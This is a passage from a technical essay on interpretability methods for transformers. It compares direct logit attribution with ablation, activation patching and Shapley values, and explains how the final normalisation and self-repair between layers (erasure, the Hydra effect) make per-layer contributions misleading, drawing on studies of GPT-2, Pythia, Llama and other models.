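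Li and Janson tried this on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". They also used counterfactual ablation, which replaces each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. Because most of the sentence stays the same, the replacement is less likely to disrupt later layers.

| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this ablation's damage (median component) |
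|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Best constant | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, about 89 per cent of the damage from zero ablation was therefore spoofing. When a contribution disagrees with a zero-ablation experiment, the contribution may be more accurate. The damage in this table has no sign, so it can be used to test whether contributions identify the important components, but not whether they correctly identify which ones raise the score.

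Direct effects are much less prone to spoofing because we alter only the final sum. No later attention or MLP sublayer receives the unusual vector, so it can affect only the last normalisation. Resampling is also noisy. McGrath and colleagues averaged over replacements from 15 other prompts and found substantial differences between individual replacements, so a single replacement is not enough.

### Activation patching

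Activation patching puts in a value that the component really produced on a related input. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, describes the procedure. The researchers run the model on a clean prompt, where it behaves as desired, and on a corrupted version of that prompt. They then run the corrupted prompt again, with one component's output copied from the clean run, and measure how much of the original behaviour returns:

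$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $\ell$ is the logit of the clean prompt's answer. If this logit is 6 on the clean prompt, 2 on the corrupted one and 5 after patching, the recovery is 0.75. The measure becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted logits are close together. It can also exceed 1, since, as *Whose Effect Is It?* notes, a circuit can recover more than the full model's logit difference.

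Which components patching can detect depends on the corrupted prompt. If it differs from the clean prompt only in a name, patching will miss components that help in the same way with any name, even if they contribute a lot to the score. Patching also measures a total effect, because the later layers recompute after the swap. A fair comparison with contributions would swap the component's output only in the final sum, then compare the change in score with the difference between the component's contributions in the two runs.

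*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that contributions are sometimes a better tool than patching. It studies prompts whose worked examples contradict each other, where some heads encode the conflict and others resolve it. Patching clean activations into the heads that encode the conflict removes it, so those heads wrongly appear to resolve it. A head's contribution instead measures what the head adds to the answer given the contradictory evidence it received. This is a good argument for using contributions to find the heads that resolve conflicts, but they don't replace interventions. The study itself ablated the heads most vulnerable to misleading examples, which changed the behaviour of the heads it had located by contribution.

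*Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied a transformer that writes mathematical formulas to fit data, and found that circuits chosen by direct logit attribution were consistently larger than those chosen by patching because they included many unnecessary components. There was no obvious cutoff for how large a component's contribution had to be to include it.

### Comparing contributions with measured effects

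With a contribution $C_i$ and a measured effect $D_i$ for every component, researchers usually summarise the agreement in one number. Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs are to a straight line. Spearman rank correlation compares only the order: it is 1 if both measures rank the components identically and −1 if one ranking reverses the other. The normalised mean absolute error compares the values themselves:

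$$\text{NMAE} = \frac{\sum_i |C_i - D_i|}{\sum_i |D_i|} \times 100\%.$$

In the example with three components, the contributions (1.0, −0.8 and 1.6) and the direct effects (0.87, −1.07 and 1.35) rank in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. The normalised error is 20 per cent.

Correlation alone can hide serious mistakes. Contributions of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with effects of −3, −2 and −1 on both measures, although every sign is wrong and the normalised error is 200 per cent. Tripling every contribution also leaves both correlations unchanged, so they cannot detect a uniform overshoot. For signed contributions, it is therefore best to report a rank correlation, a normalised error and the share of components with the correct sign.

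*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared activation patching in robot models with attribution patching, which approximates it with less computation by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient of the output. The two methods agreed closely in GR00T N1.7, with a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a rank correlation of 0.972. In π0.5, the approximation predicted that one type of change would have the largest positive effect, but the measured effect was negative. Good agreement in one model is therefore weak evidence that an approximation will work in another.

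### Leave-one-out and deletion tests

In October 2025, You et al. published a test of layer-wise relevance propagation in transformers, comparing its results with those of leave-one-out. They used BERT-base, a 12-layer model, trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. The datasets were SST, which has short texts, and IMDB, which has longer ones. For leave-one-out, they masked each token in turn and measured the change in the predicted logit. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between these changes and the token relevances for each text.

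The study covers input tokens rather than layers, but it tests the same rules that pass relevance back through the layers. Leave-one-out measures total effects because it reruns the whole network after each removal. That makes it a fairer standard for relevance propagation, which follows the input's influence through later layers, than it would be for direct logit attribution.

You et al. also ran deletion tests, which remove tokens in order of their attributed importance and track the model's output. If the order is right, the prediction should degrade faster when the most relevant tokens are removed first than when the least relevant are. The deletion score is the gap between these two results.

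| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion score, SST | Deletion score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP, which treats attention weights as constants, agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP on SST and about equally well on IMDB. Even its correlation of 0.52 is modest, because a straight-line fit would explain only about a quarter of the variation.

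You et al. mainly blame AttnLRP's softmax rule. When all attention logits are equal, the softmax still produces positive weights, and the rule spreads relevance over tokens whose removal might change nothing. The rule also relies on the slope at the observed logits, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a token. To locate the problem, they switched individual layers and groups of layers from AttnLRP to CP-LRP. Switching the middle and later layers improved agreement most. On SST, the largest gains from switching a single layer came around layers 6 and 10.

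This comparison doesn't fully isolate the softmax rule, because CP-LRP also drops AttnLRP's equal division of relevance between attention weights and values. The image classifiers without a softmax test the division rule separately. AttnLRP's relevances for the two orders of multiplication correlated at 0.79 with each other but barely correlated with leave-one-out (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave identical results for both orders but correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out, so consistency between equivalent networks doesn't guarantee correct predictions about removal.

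On deletion scores, however, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on SST, and on IMDB both scored about twice as high as leave-one-out itself. One likely reason is redundancy. If a review calls a film "dull" and "boring", removing either word alone may hardly change the score, so leave-one-out ranks both low, although removing both would matter. The same problem arises in splits into layers when two components do similar work, so it is useful to remove components in groups as well as one at a time.

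Masking tokens can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. Sarpong and Commey describe one remedy, which is to remove the supposedly important features from the whole dataset, train a new model, and see whether it does worse than one trained with random features removed. This avoids unfamiliar inputs, but retraining takes a lot of computation, and the new model may use the remaining features differently from the original model.

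### A reporting checklist

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed ten items that every study using additive attributions should report. These include at least one measure of faithfulness, one of stability (how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly), and a test with randomised weights or labels. An explanation that stays the same when the model's weights are random can't be explaining the model. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two older methods for images, failed the test with random weights.

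Mechanistic interpretability is outside the checklist's scope, but the items carry over easily. The last column below applies them to layer contributions.

| Item | What Sarpong and Commey want reported | For layer contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and number explained | Raw logit, logit difference, reward or reward difference |
| 2 | Features and how they are grouped | Sublayers, heads or neurons; signed or absolute values |
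| 3 | Reference | Zero, an average output or a competing response |
| 4 | Meaning of a feature's absence | Zero, mean or resample ablation |
| 5 | Path or sampling design | Fixed final scale, or the rule for nonlinear layers |
| 6 | Axioms satisfied and violated | Whether contributions add up, with the reconstruction ratio |
| 7 | Approximation error and randomness | Number format, number of resampled inputs and random seeds |
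| 8 | Sanity checks | Contributions after randomising the weights |
| 9 | Faithfulness and stability | Error against direct effects; change under small edits to the text |
| 10 | Known failure modes | Changes in the final scale; later layers that compensate |

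## How does normalisation break additivity?

Contributions add up to the score only while the final normalisation scale $s$ stays at its observed value. If we remove one component from the final sum, the model divides by a different scale, which changes the contributions of the other components even though they still add the same vectors.

In the example with the final vector (1, 7), the scale is 5, the score direction is (2, 1), and the three contributions are 1.0, −0.8 and 1.6. The table shows the effect of removing one component from the final sum while keeping the other two outputs unchanged.

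| Component removed | Other two contributions at the old scale | New scale | Score after removal | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.8 | 4.30 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Attention sublayer | 2.6 | 4.53 | 2.87 | −1.07 |
| MLP sublayer | 0.2 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 1.35 |

Removing the embedding lowers the scale from 5 to 4.30, which raises the total of the other two contributions from 0.8 to 0.93. The score therefore drops by 0.87 instead of 1.0. The scale also falls when either of the other contributions is removed, so the direct effects add up to 1.15 instead of 1.8.

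To see where the gap comes from, let $y$ be the score without the bias, $C_i$ the contribution of component $i$, and $s_i$ the scale after its removal. The other components contributed $y - C_i$ at the old scale, and the new scale multiplies this by $s/s_i$. The direct effect is therefore

$$D_i = y - \frac{s}{s_i}(y - C_i) = C_i - \left(\frac{s}{s_i} - 1\right)(y - C_i).$$

The last term is the error from holding the scale fixed. It depends on how much the scale changes and on what all the other components contribute, so it can easily exceed a small component's own contribution. Suppose an attention head contributes +0.5 to a logit of 15, and the scale is 5 per cent smaller without it. Removing the head raises the logit to 14.5 / 0.95 = 15.26, so the head's direct effect is −0.26 even though its contribution is positive.

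Removing a component usually makes the scale smaller. For a component vector $c_i$ and a stream $h$ with $d$ entries,

$$s_i^2 = s^2 - \frac{2\,h \cdot c_i - c_i \cdot c_i}{d}.$$

If $c_i$ is at right angles to the rest of the stream, $h \cdot c_i$ equals $c_i \cdot c_i$ and the scale has to fall. It rises only if the component was cancelling a good part of what the others had added. In a stream with thousands of entries, two unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles, so a fall is the normal case. (For LayerNorm, the same formula holds once we have subtracted each vector's mean.)

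### A component that makes up half of the final vector

Suppose one component adds (0.5, 3.5), half of the final vector. Its contribution is 4.5 / 5 = 0.9, half the score. Removing it leaves (0.5, 3.5), which has a scale of 2.5 and a score of 4.5 / 2.5 = 1.8, the same as before, so the component's direct effect is zero. A component that made up 90 per cent of the final vector would contribute 90 per cent of the score, and removing it wouldn't change the score either.

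Normalisation removes a vector's overall length. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) proves that, as a result, the gradient of any loss has no component along the final vector when a model has a final normalisation. The model therefore can't lower its loss just by making that vector longer.

The component with half the vector may still be important, even though its direct effect is zero. If a second component supplies the other half, its direct effect is also zero, but removing both leaves no score. Shapley values average over both orders of adding the halves, which gives each half 0.9, the same as its contribution. Shapley values and contributions do not generally match, however. For the original three components, the Shapley values are 1.74, −1.60 and 1.66. They add up to 1.8, but the attention sublayer's value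 is twice its contribution, because the average includes partial sums with much smaller scales than the model's actual scale.

The sum of the direct effects also changes as we divide the network more finely. If we cut each of the three vectors into 100 equal slices, the contributions still add up to 1.8, but the 300 direct effects add up to less than 0.01. With many small components at right angles to one another, the direct effects would add up to about half the score. So we can use a direct effect to measure what removing one component does, but we can't read it as that component's share of the score.

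### Removing a head can raise the score it supported

The compensation by later layers that McGrath and colleagues observed is one form of self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) showed that the final normalisation also causes some self-repair.

They isolated this effect in Pythia-160M, a small language model whose attention and MLP sublayers run side by side within each layer. No sublayer comes after an attention head in the last layer, so only the final normalisation can respond to its removal. They tested one such head on a million tokens of text and kept the 2 per cent of tokens on which it most raised the correct next token's logit. On these tokens, they compared the final normalisation's scale before and after ablating the head. The scale fell on 90.7 per cent of them when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text,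 on 98.8 per cent when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros.

A smaller scale amplifies the other components' contributions, which can more than make up for the loss of the head. The formula for $D_i$ implies that removing a component raises a positive score whenever the component's share of the score is smaller than the percentage by which the scale falls. The head that contributed 0.5 to a logit of 15 had a share of only 3.3 per cent, and the scale fell by 5 per cent, so removing it raised the logit. Rushing and Nanda found that replacing the output of another last-layer head of Pythia-160M with zeros could raise the correct token's logit even where the head's own contribution to it was positive. For one head in that layer, zeroing the output shortened the stream by around 5 per cent.

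Even a small change in scale can matter. If two tokens' logits are 10 apart and the scale falls by about 2 per cent, the gap grows by about 0.2. Rushing and Nanda consider a head's direct effect significant when it reaches about 1 logit, so 0.2 is a sizeable correction.

They estimate that across several models the change in scale makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. This number is rough because it covers only the 2 per cent of tokens on which each head contributed most, and because they capped every token's percentage between 0 and 100 to limit extreme values. They say one could also read it as the share of cases in which the scale's effect was larger than the head's. It is good evidence that the effect exists in many models, but I wouldn't use it to correct individual contributions.

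The word "repair" is a little misleading here, because the division by $s$ happens whether or not it helps. Rushing and Nanda think this part of self-repair is a side effect of how ablation changes the length of the stream. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or freezing the scale while ablating.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

To measure how much the scale distorts contributions, it helps to have a model without one. Baroni and colleagues produced such models from all four sizes of GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019 with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each LayerNorm with

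$$\text{FakeLN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\bar{\sigma}} + \beta,$$

where $\bar{\sigma}$ is the average scale over many tokens, which they froze at the moment of replacement. The division no longer depends on the input, so the whole step is linear apart from the constant $\beta$.

Replacing every LayerNorm at once damaged the model irreparably, so the researchers replaced them one at a time while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They started with the LayerNorms before the MLP sublayers. They then replaced those before attention, splitting each into one for the queries and keys and another for the values, and finished with the LayerNorm at the end of the model. An extra loss term encouraged similar scales at all token positions. For GPT-2 Small, the replacements took place between steps 20 and 104 of a 300-step run. GPT-2 XL, the largest model, has 12 times as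 many parameters, but its 800-step run used only about 2.6 times as much text.

Fine-tuning itself lowers the loss on OpenWebText, so the fair comparison is with models that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. The last column of the table comes from Kanavalau and colleagues, who later removed LayerNorm with a different procedure.

| GPT-2 size | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm (Baroni and colleagues) | Without LayerNorm (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
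|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 |

In Baroni and colleagues' models, the loss was higher by 0.067 for GPT-2 Small and by 0.025 for GPT-2 XL. The geometric mean probability of the correct token was therefore about 6.5 and 2.5 per cent lower, respectively. On a second, filtered collection of texts, the loss was between 0.03 and 0.10 higher than that of the best model with LayerNorm. More fine-tuning didn't close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to give a small but lasting benefit.

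GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm failed severely on the unfiltered version of the second collection, with a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. Three of the 10,000 sequences caused this. They contained tokens or token combinations absent from OpenWebText, such as tabs in computer code, and the loss on single tokens reached the millions. The logits could probably grow so large because no final division limited them. Kanavalau and colleagues' version of GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.65 on the same collection, so removing LayerNorm doesn't have to cause this failure.

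Baroni and colleagues used these models to test direct logit attribution. They computed how much each attention head in GPT-2 Small contributed to the correct next token's logit, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They compared this contribution with the head's direct effect, recomputing the normalisation scale each time they removed a head.

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Normalised mean absolute error | 95 per cent confidence interval |
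|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| Without LayerNorm | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

The zero follows from the algebra, so it mainly confirms that the code was right. The 49 per cent is more informative. It means that in an ordinary GPT-2, the typical gap between a head's contribution and its direct effect is about half the size of a typical direct effect.

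I think this is less damaging than it sounds. Suppose every head changed the scale by the same factor $k = s/s_i$ on a given token. The direct effects would then be $kC_i - (k-1)y$, which ranks the heads in the same order as their contributions. The error would be large, but it would change only the signs and sizes of the effects. In practice, $k$ differs between heads, and a single average error doesn't measure how much this changes the ranking. The error also grows with $y$, so it depends on the choice of score. Baroni and colleagues used the logit of the correct token, and the average error could be quite different for the difference between two logits.

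They also expected removing LayerNorm to improve attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate of activation patching. Normalisation is a likely source of error in the estimate because its gradient is zero along the direction of the stream. They compared the estimates with real patching on 480 prompts in which one person gives something to another, patching the stream before each layer of GPT-2 Small. Without LayerNorm the estimates were no more accurate: the average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. Other nonlinear parts, such as the softmax inside attention, presumably cause the errors. So removing normalisation makes the final sum exact, but it doesn't make the rest of the network close to linear.

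### Neurons that act through the scale

Some neurons appear to affect the output almost entirely through the final scale. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons in the last MLP sublayer that write large vectors in directions to which the output matrix is almost insensitive. These vectors barely change the differences between logits directly, but they make the stream longer. This increases the scale the stream is divided by, which shrinks all the differences between logits and makes the model less confident. For example, if two tokens have logits of 6 and 3 and the scale grows by half, the logits become 4 and 2. Between these two tokens, the first is still more likely, but its probability drops from 95 to 88 per cent.

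These neurons have almost no effect on a list of contributions, because their vectors are nearly perpendicular to the score direction by which the list multiplies them. Stolfo and colleagues found them in both GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B, so they aren't specific to one model family.

The models without LayerNorm allow a direct test of how these neurons work. Baroni and colleagues selected the top three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium, which were the same in the original model, the fine-tuned model with LayerNorm and the fine-tuned model without it, and fixed each neuron's activation at its average. This raised the loss in the original model and had a much weaker effect in the fine-tuned model with LayerNorm. It had no effect in the model without LayerNorm, because these neurons cannot influence the output when the scale is constant.

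The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions, which measures how widely they spread probability over the possible tokens, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from presumably 0.019 to 0.034. The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but gives its confidence interval as 0.018 to 0.020. Baroni and colleagues doubt that the loss of confidence neurons explains all of the overconfidence.

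The scale could affect results more in a reward model than in a language model. All the logits for one token position share a single scale, so (leaving biases aside) it can't change which of them is largest. Two responses to a prompt have separate scales, so the scale can change which one gets the higher reward. If response A has a product of 9 with the score direction and a scale of 5, its reward is 1.8. Response B, with a product of 8 and a scale of 4, gets 2.0, although A would score higher if the scales were equal. A reward model also has only one score direction, so a stream with 4,096 entries has 4,095 independent directions in which a component can affect the reward only by changing the scale, at least through the final sum. The experiments on confidence neurons used language models, so they don't establish whether reward models have learned to use the scale in these ways.

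### Fixing, recomputing or removing the scale

There are three ways to deal with the problem, and each gives up something different.

| Method | Do the terms add up to the score? | Do they match direct effects? | Examples of models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the scale fixed | Yes | No | Sentiment classifiers, graph transformers, GPT-2 Small |
| Recompute the scale for each removal | No | Yes | GPT-2 Small |
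| Remove normalisation from the model | Yes | Yes | GPT-2 Small to XL, models with 1 to 30 million parameters |

Holding the scale fixed is the usual choice. It is convenient, and some evidence also supports it. Ali and colleagues treated the scale as a constant in gradient-based explanations of which inputs mattered. They tested the explanations by starting from an empty input and restoring its parts, such as words, in order of relevance. If the explanation is good, the model's probability for the correct class should rise quickly. Fixing only the normalisation scales improved this measure on all nine datasets, for instance from 0.847 to 0.907 on film reviews. Fixing only the attention weights helped less, and slightly worsened the results on two datasets. These tests concern inputs rather than layers, but they suggest that treating the scale as constant can give a more useful explanation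 than including its gradient.

Recomputing the scale is better for estimating what would happen without a component. It also takes little compute, because the formula for $s_i^2$ needs only two extra dot products per component, $h \cdot c_i$ and $c_i \cdot c_i$, so we can calculate every direct effect from a single stored run. I would report both numbers for each component and treat the sign as doubtful if it differs between them.

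For a preference pair, part of the error cancels, and the cancellation is greatest when removing the component changes both responses' scales by a similar factor. Suppose we remove a component from both responses, the other components contribute 8 to one reward and 7 to the other, and $s/s_i$ is 1.05 for both. The errors are 0.40 and 0.35, so the difference in reward is off by only 0.05. If the second ratio were 1.02, the errors would be 0.40 and 0.14, and the difference would be off by 0.26.

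Removing normalisation is the only option that satisfies both conditions, but it changes the model. In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the vector at the first token grows to a length of about 3,600, far longer than at other positions. In Baroni and colleagues' version without LayerNorm, it stays between roughly 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that direct at least 30 per cent of their attention to the first token also falls, from 55.3 to 45.3 per cent. Contributions calculated in the new model are exact for that model but may be wrong for the original.

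Work since 2025 has made removal easier. Kanavalau and colleagues replace the normalisations gradually and all at once. For RMSNorm, their layer computes

$$g\,\frac{\gamma \odot h}{s} + (1 - g)\,\kappa\,(\gamma' \odot h),$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant that they estimate early in training, $\gamma'$ is a second set of learned gains, and $g$ falls smoothly from 1 to 0. They trained small models from scratch on simple children's stories. Removing every normalisation raised the loss by 0.8 to 1.8 per cent, not counting one failed run that they excluded.

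The default version by Kanavalau and colleagues keeps the final normalisation, which is the one that makes contributions differ from direct effects. It is harder to remove because, as follows from their result about gradients, a model without it that already favours the correct token can lower its loss by making the whole stream longer. If the correct token leads its only rival by 1 logit, it has a probability of 73 per cent. Doubling the stream's length doubles the lead and raises the probability to 88 per cent, although the model has learned nothing new. Kanavalau and colleagues prevent this growth with a penalty that keeps the stream's scale near a fixed target. The Bradley-Terry loss of reward models has the same form as a choice between two tokens, so a reward model without a final normalisation would probably need a similar penalty.

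Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, wanted a network simple enough for a computer program to prove statements about parts of it. He removed all 25 LayerNorms from a model the size of GPT-2 Small with modified attention and activation functions, and the loss rose by only 0.0087. But this was a single run with 5,000 additional training steps. There was no control model that had the same extra training and kept its LayerNorms, so removing them could have raised the loss by more than 0.0087.

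The largest model in these removal experiments is GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. The two reward models that Nadaf examined have 8 billion each and still contain their normalisation layers. For models like these, the practical options are to hold the scale fixed or recompute it.

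## How do interactions between layers break additivity?

In a model without normalisation, each component's contribution equals its direct effect on the score. This can still be a very poor prediction of how the score changes when someone removes the component, because later layers compute their outputs from a stream that includes the component's output. Anything the component causes later layers to add counts as those layers' contribution.

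### Cancellation, backup and joint dependence

Suppose an early layer contributes +3 to the score, and a later layer reads that output from the residual stream and contributes −3. Researchers call this erasure. Removing the early layer leaves the score unchanged, because the later layer's −3 disappears along with the +3.

McGrath and colleagues contrast erasure with a kind of backup that looks the same in an ablation experiment. The later layer adds nothing while the early layer's +3 is present, but adds 3 when the +3 is missing. The early layer again has a contribution of +3 and a total effect of zero. Under erasure, the −3 in the list of contributions is a sign of the interaction, but with a backup the later layer's contribution is zero, so the list looks the same as if the early layer had produced the score alone.

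Components can also affect the score only in combination. Suppose two components write the numbers $a$ and $b$ into the stream, in directions that don't affect the score directly, and a later MLP neuron turns them into the score $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$. With $a = b = 1$, the score is 1. Removing either input lowers it to 0, so the two drops add up to 2, twice the score. Direct logit attribution assigns the whole score to the MLP sublayer and nothing to the two components.

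Shapley values divide the score among components that interact. For $n$ components, the Shapley value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[ v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi) \big],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all orders of adding the components, $P_i^\pi$ is the set that comes before $i$ in that order, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the components in $S$ are active. In the ReLU example, the input that comes first adds nothing, because ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, and the input that comes second adds 1. Averaging the two orders gives each input one half.

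| Case | Score | Contributions | Drop in score on removal | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure (early layer, later layer) | 0 | +3, −3 | 0, −3 | 1.5, −1.5 |
| Backup (early layer, later layer) | 3 | +3, 0 | 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Joint dependence (input a, input b) | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The Shapley values add up to the score in every row if the score is zero when all components are off. But different kinds of interaction can produce the same values. The earlier DeepLIFT example, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$, again gives each input one half, although removing just one of them doesn't change the score. The values also depend on what counts as a component. If the MLP sublayer in the ReLU example can be switched off too, the score is nonzero only when all three parts are on, and each gets a third.

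The amount of computation is a further obstacle. A 32-layer transformer has 65 components at the level of sublayers, which gives about 37 quintillion possible combinations, so researchers would have to sample a small number of orders. Most of the combinations would also lack dozens of components at once, and the behaviour of such a damaged network is weak evidence of how the intact one works.

### Erasure in a four-layer model

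The first direct tests of these interactions date from 2023 and 2024, and used models that are small or old by current standards. Elhage and colleagues had already speculated in 2021 that some components free up room in the residual stream by deleting what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers and 512 entries in its stream. To measure how much of a head's output $b$ the stream $a$ still contains at a later point, they used the projection ratio

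$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the stream contains all of the output, and 0 means that it contains none. On 300 samples of the model's training text, the ratio for one head in the first layer stayed close to 1 until the attention sublayer of the third layer, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that sublayer wrote in the direction opposite to the first-layer head's output, and together they removed a median of 91 per cent of it.

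To check that the six heads were reacting to the first-layer head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that head's output from the values the six heads read. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so the six heads' opposition depended almost entirely on the output they erased.

The first-layer head's contribution to the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens had a correlation of −0.70 with the part of the six heads' contribution that depended on it. On average, the six heads cancelled about 61 per cent of what the first-layer head appeared to contribute.

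Janiak and colleagues then constructed prompts on which this would mislead a researcher. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top", and the first-layer head seems to support "bottom". But the head's contribution hardly changed when they replaced its input with unrelated text, so it favours "bottom" by about the same amount whatever the prompt. Other heads' large contributions changed a great deal in the same test, as expected of heads that use the prompt.

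Measuring this head's contribution relative to its average output would have revealed the error, because a constant contribution would then be zero. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging contributions over prompts with different correct answers, which has a similar effect, and checking them with activation patching. They studied one head in one small model and chose the answers because they matched that head's output, so we can't infer from these prompts how common the error is.

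### The Hydra effect and self-repair

McGrath and colleagues tested which later layers compensate for a missing sublayer. They ablated one sublayer at a time in their 32-layer model, on 1,209 factual prompts, and recorded how each later sublayer's contribution to the leading answer changed. For example, when they ablated the attention sublayer in layer 18, the one in layer 20 contributed much more, while the contributions of other attention sublayers barely changed. They called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrew severed heads.

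By contrast, many of the late MLP sublayers lowered the leading answer's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. This is erasure, as in the four-layer model. The more an attention sublayer raised the answer's logit, the more the MLP sublayers lowered it.

Together, the two responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost logits at the middle layers. After early ablations, most of the compensation came from attention, but by layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLP sublayers erasing less. At that layer, a straight-line fit between the ablated sublayer's contribution and the compensation explained 92 per cent of the variation. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout and still compensated, so dropout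 isn't necessary for the effect.

Rushing and Nanda extended these tests to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the gap between the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the ablated head's own contribution:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta C_{\text{head}}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. This is the sum of the changes in the contributions of all later heads and MLP sublayers, plus a remainder from the final normalisation.

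In the MLP sublayers, a few neurons accounted for a large share of the compensation for an ablated head. The last MLP sublayer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. After one head in layer 30 was ablated, the most responsive neuron made up for at least a tenth of the head's contribution on more than 40 per cent of the tokens tested, which were those the head supported most. Such neurons had often lowered the score of the head's answer in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation. The most responsive neurons differed from one text to another. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

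Rushing and Nanda found no rule, such as "later layers restore 70 per cent", that held for individual heads and tokens. Some heads had large contributions that were unrelated to the effect of ablating them, and on some tokens the ablation improved the prediction. One therefore can't correct a list of contributions by multiplying them all by the same factor.

Researchers suggest that many components refine a provisional answer already in the residual stream. If one head fails to copy a name, the stream still lacks it, so a later head that can copy names does so. Some heads' contributions shrank when researchers fed each head's own output back into its input, which supports this explanation. But later layers don't seem to make up for heads that perform basic operations, such as looking up the previous token, which counts against it.

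### Tests on newer models

Ablation experiments do not show whether these interactions matter in an intact network. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* tests this on ordinary runs by comparing the vectors that adjacent layers add. Over about 100,000 tokens, the cosine similarity between these vectors averaged about −0.2 in the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families. If the two vectors have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means the later layer removes a fifth of what the earlier one added. Layers further apart showed no opposition on average.

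The researchers also scaled the earlier layer's vector in the residual stream by factors between 0 and 2, and the later layer's opposing contribution grew roughly in proportion to the factor. When they removed the vector entirely, some later layers added a little in its direction, partly replacing it. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5 per cent of training and visible after 21 per cent, so training produces it.

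GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't have this pattern. Much of the research on direct logit attribution has used GPT-2, so that research may underestimate how much neighbouring layers cancel each other in newer models. But the measurement covers whole vectors of thousands of entries, and two vectors can oppose each other overall while both raising a particular score.

An ablation also can't distinguish a backup that switches on from a component that always pushes back in proportion to its input, because it compares only two states of the network. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) changed a signal gradually instead, in four models that were asked whether statements were true or false. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, one from each. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half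 of the effect on the verdict.

Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons from their normal values ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda = 0$) to the values they have on the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$). At each step, they measured the effect $E$ of 81 later neurons and other fixed directions on the verdict. They found that it mostly followed a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda.$$

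In 68 of the 81 cases, the slope $\gamma$ was clearly different from zero. It was negative in 52, so the later component opposed the earlier signal in proportion to the signal's strength. It was positive in the other 16, so the component passed the signal on. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the results at two others, explaining between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model.

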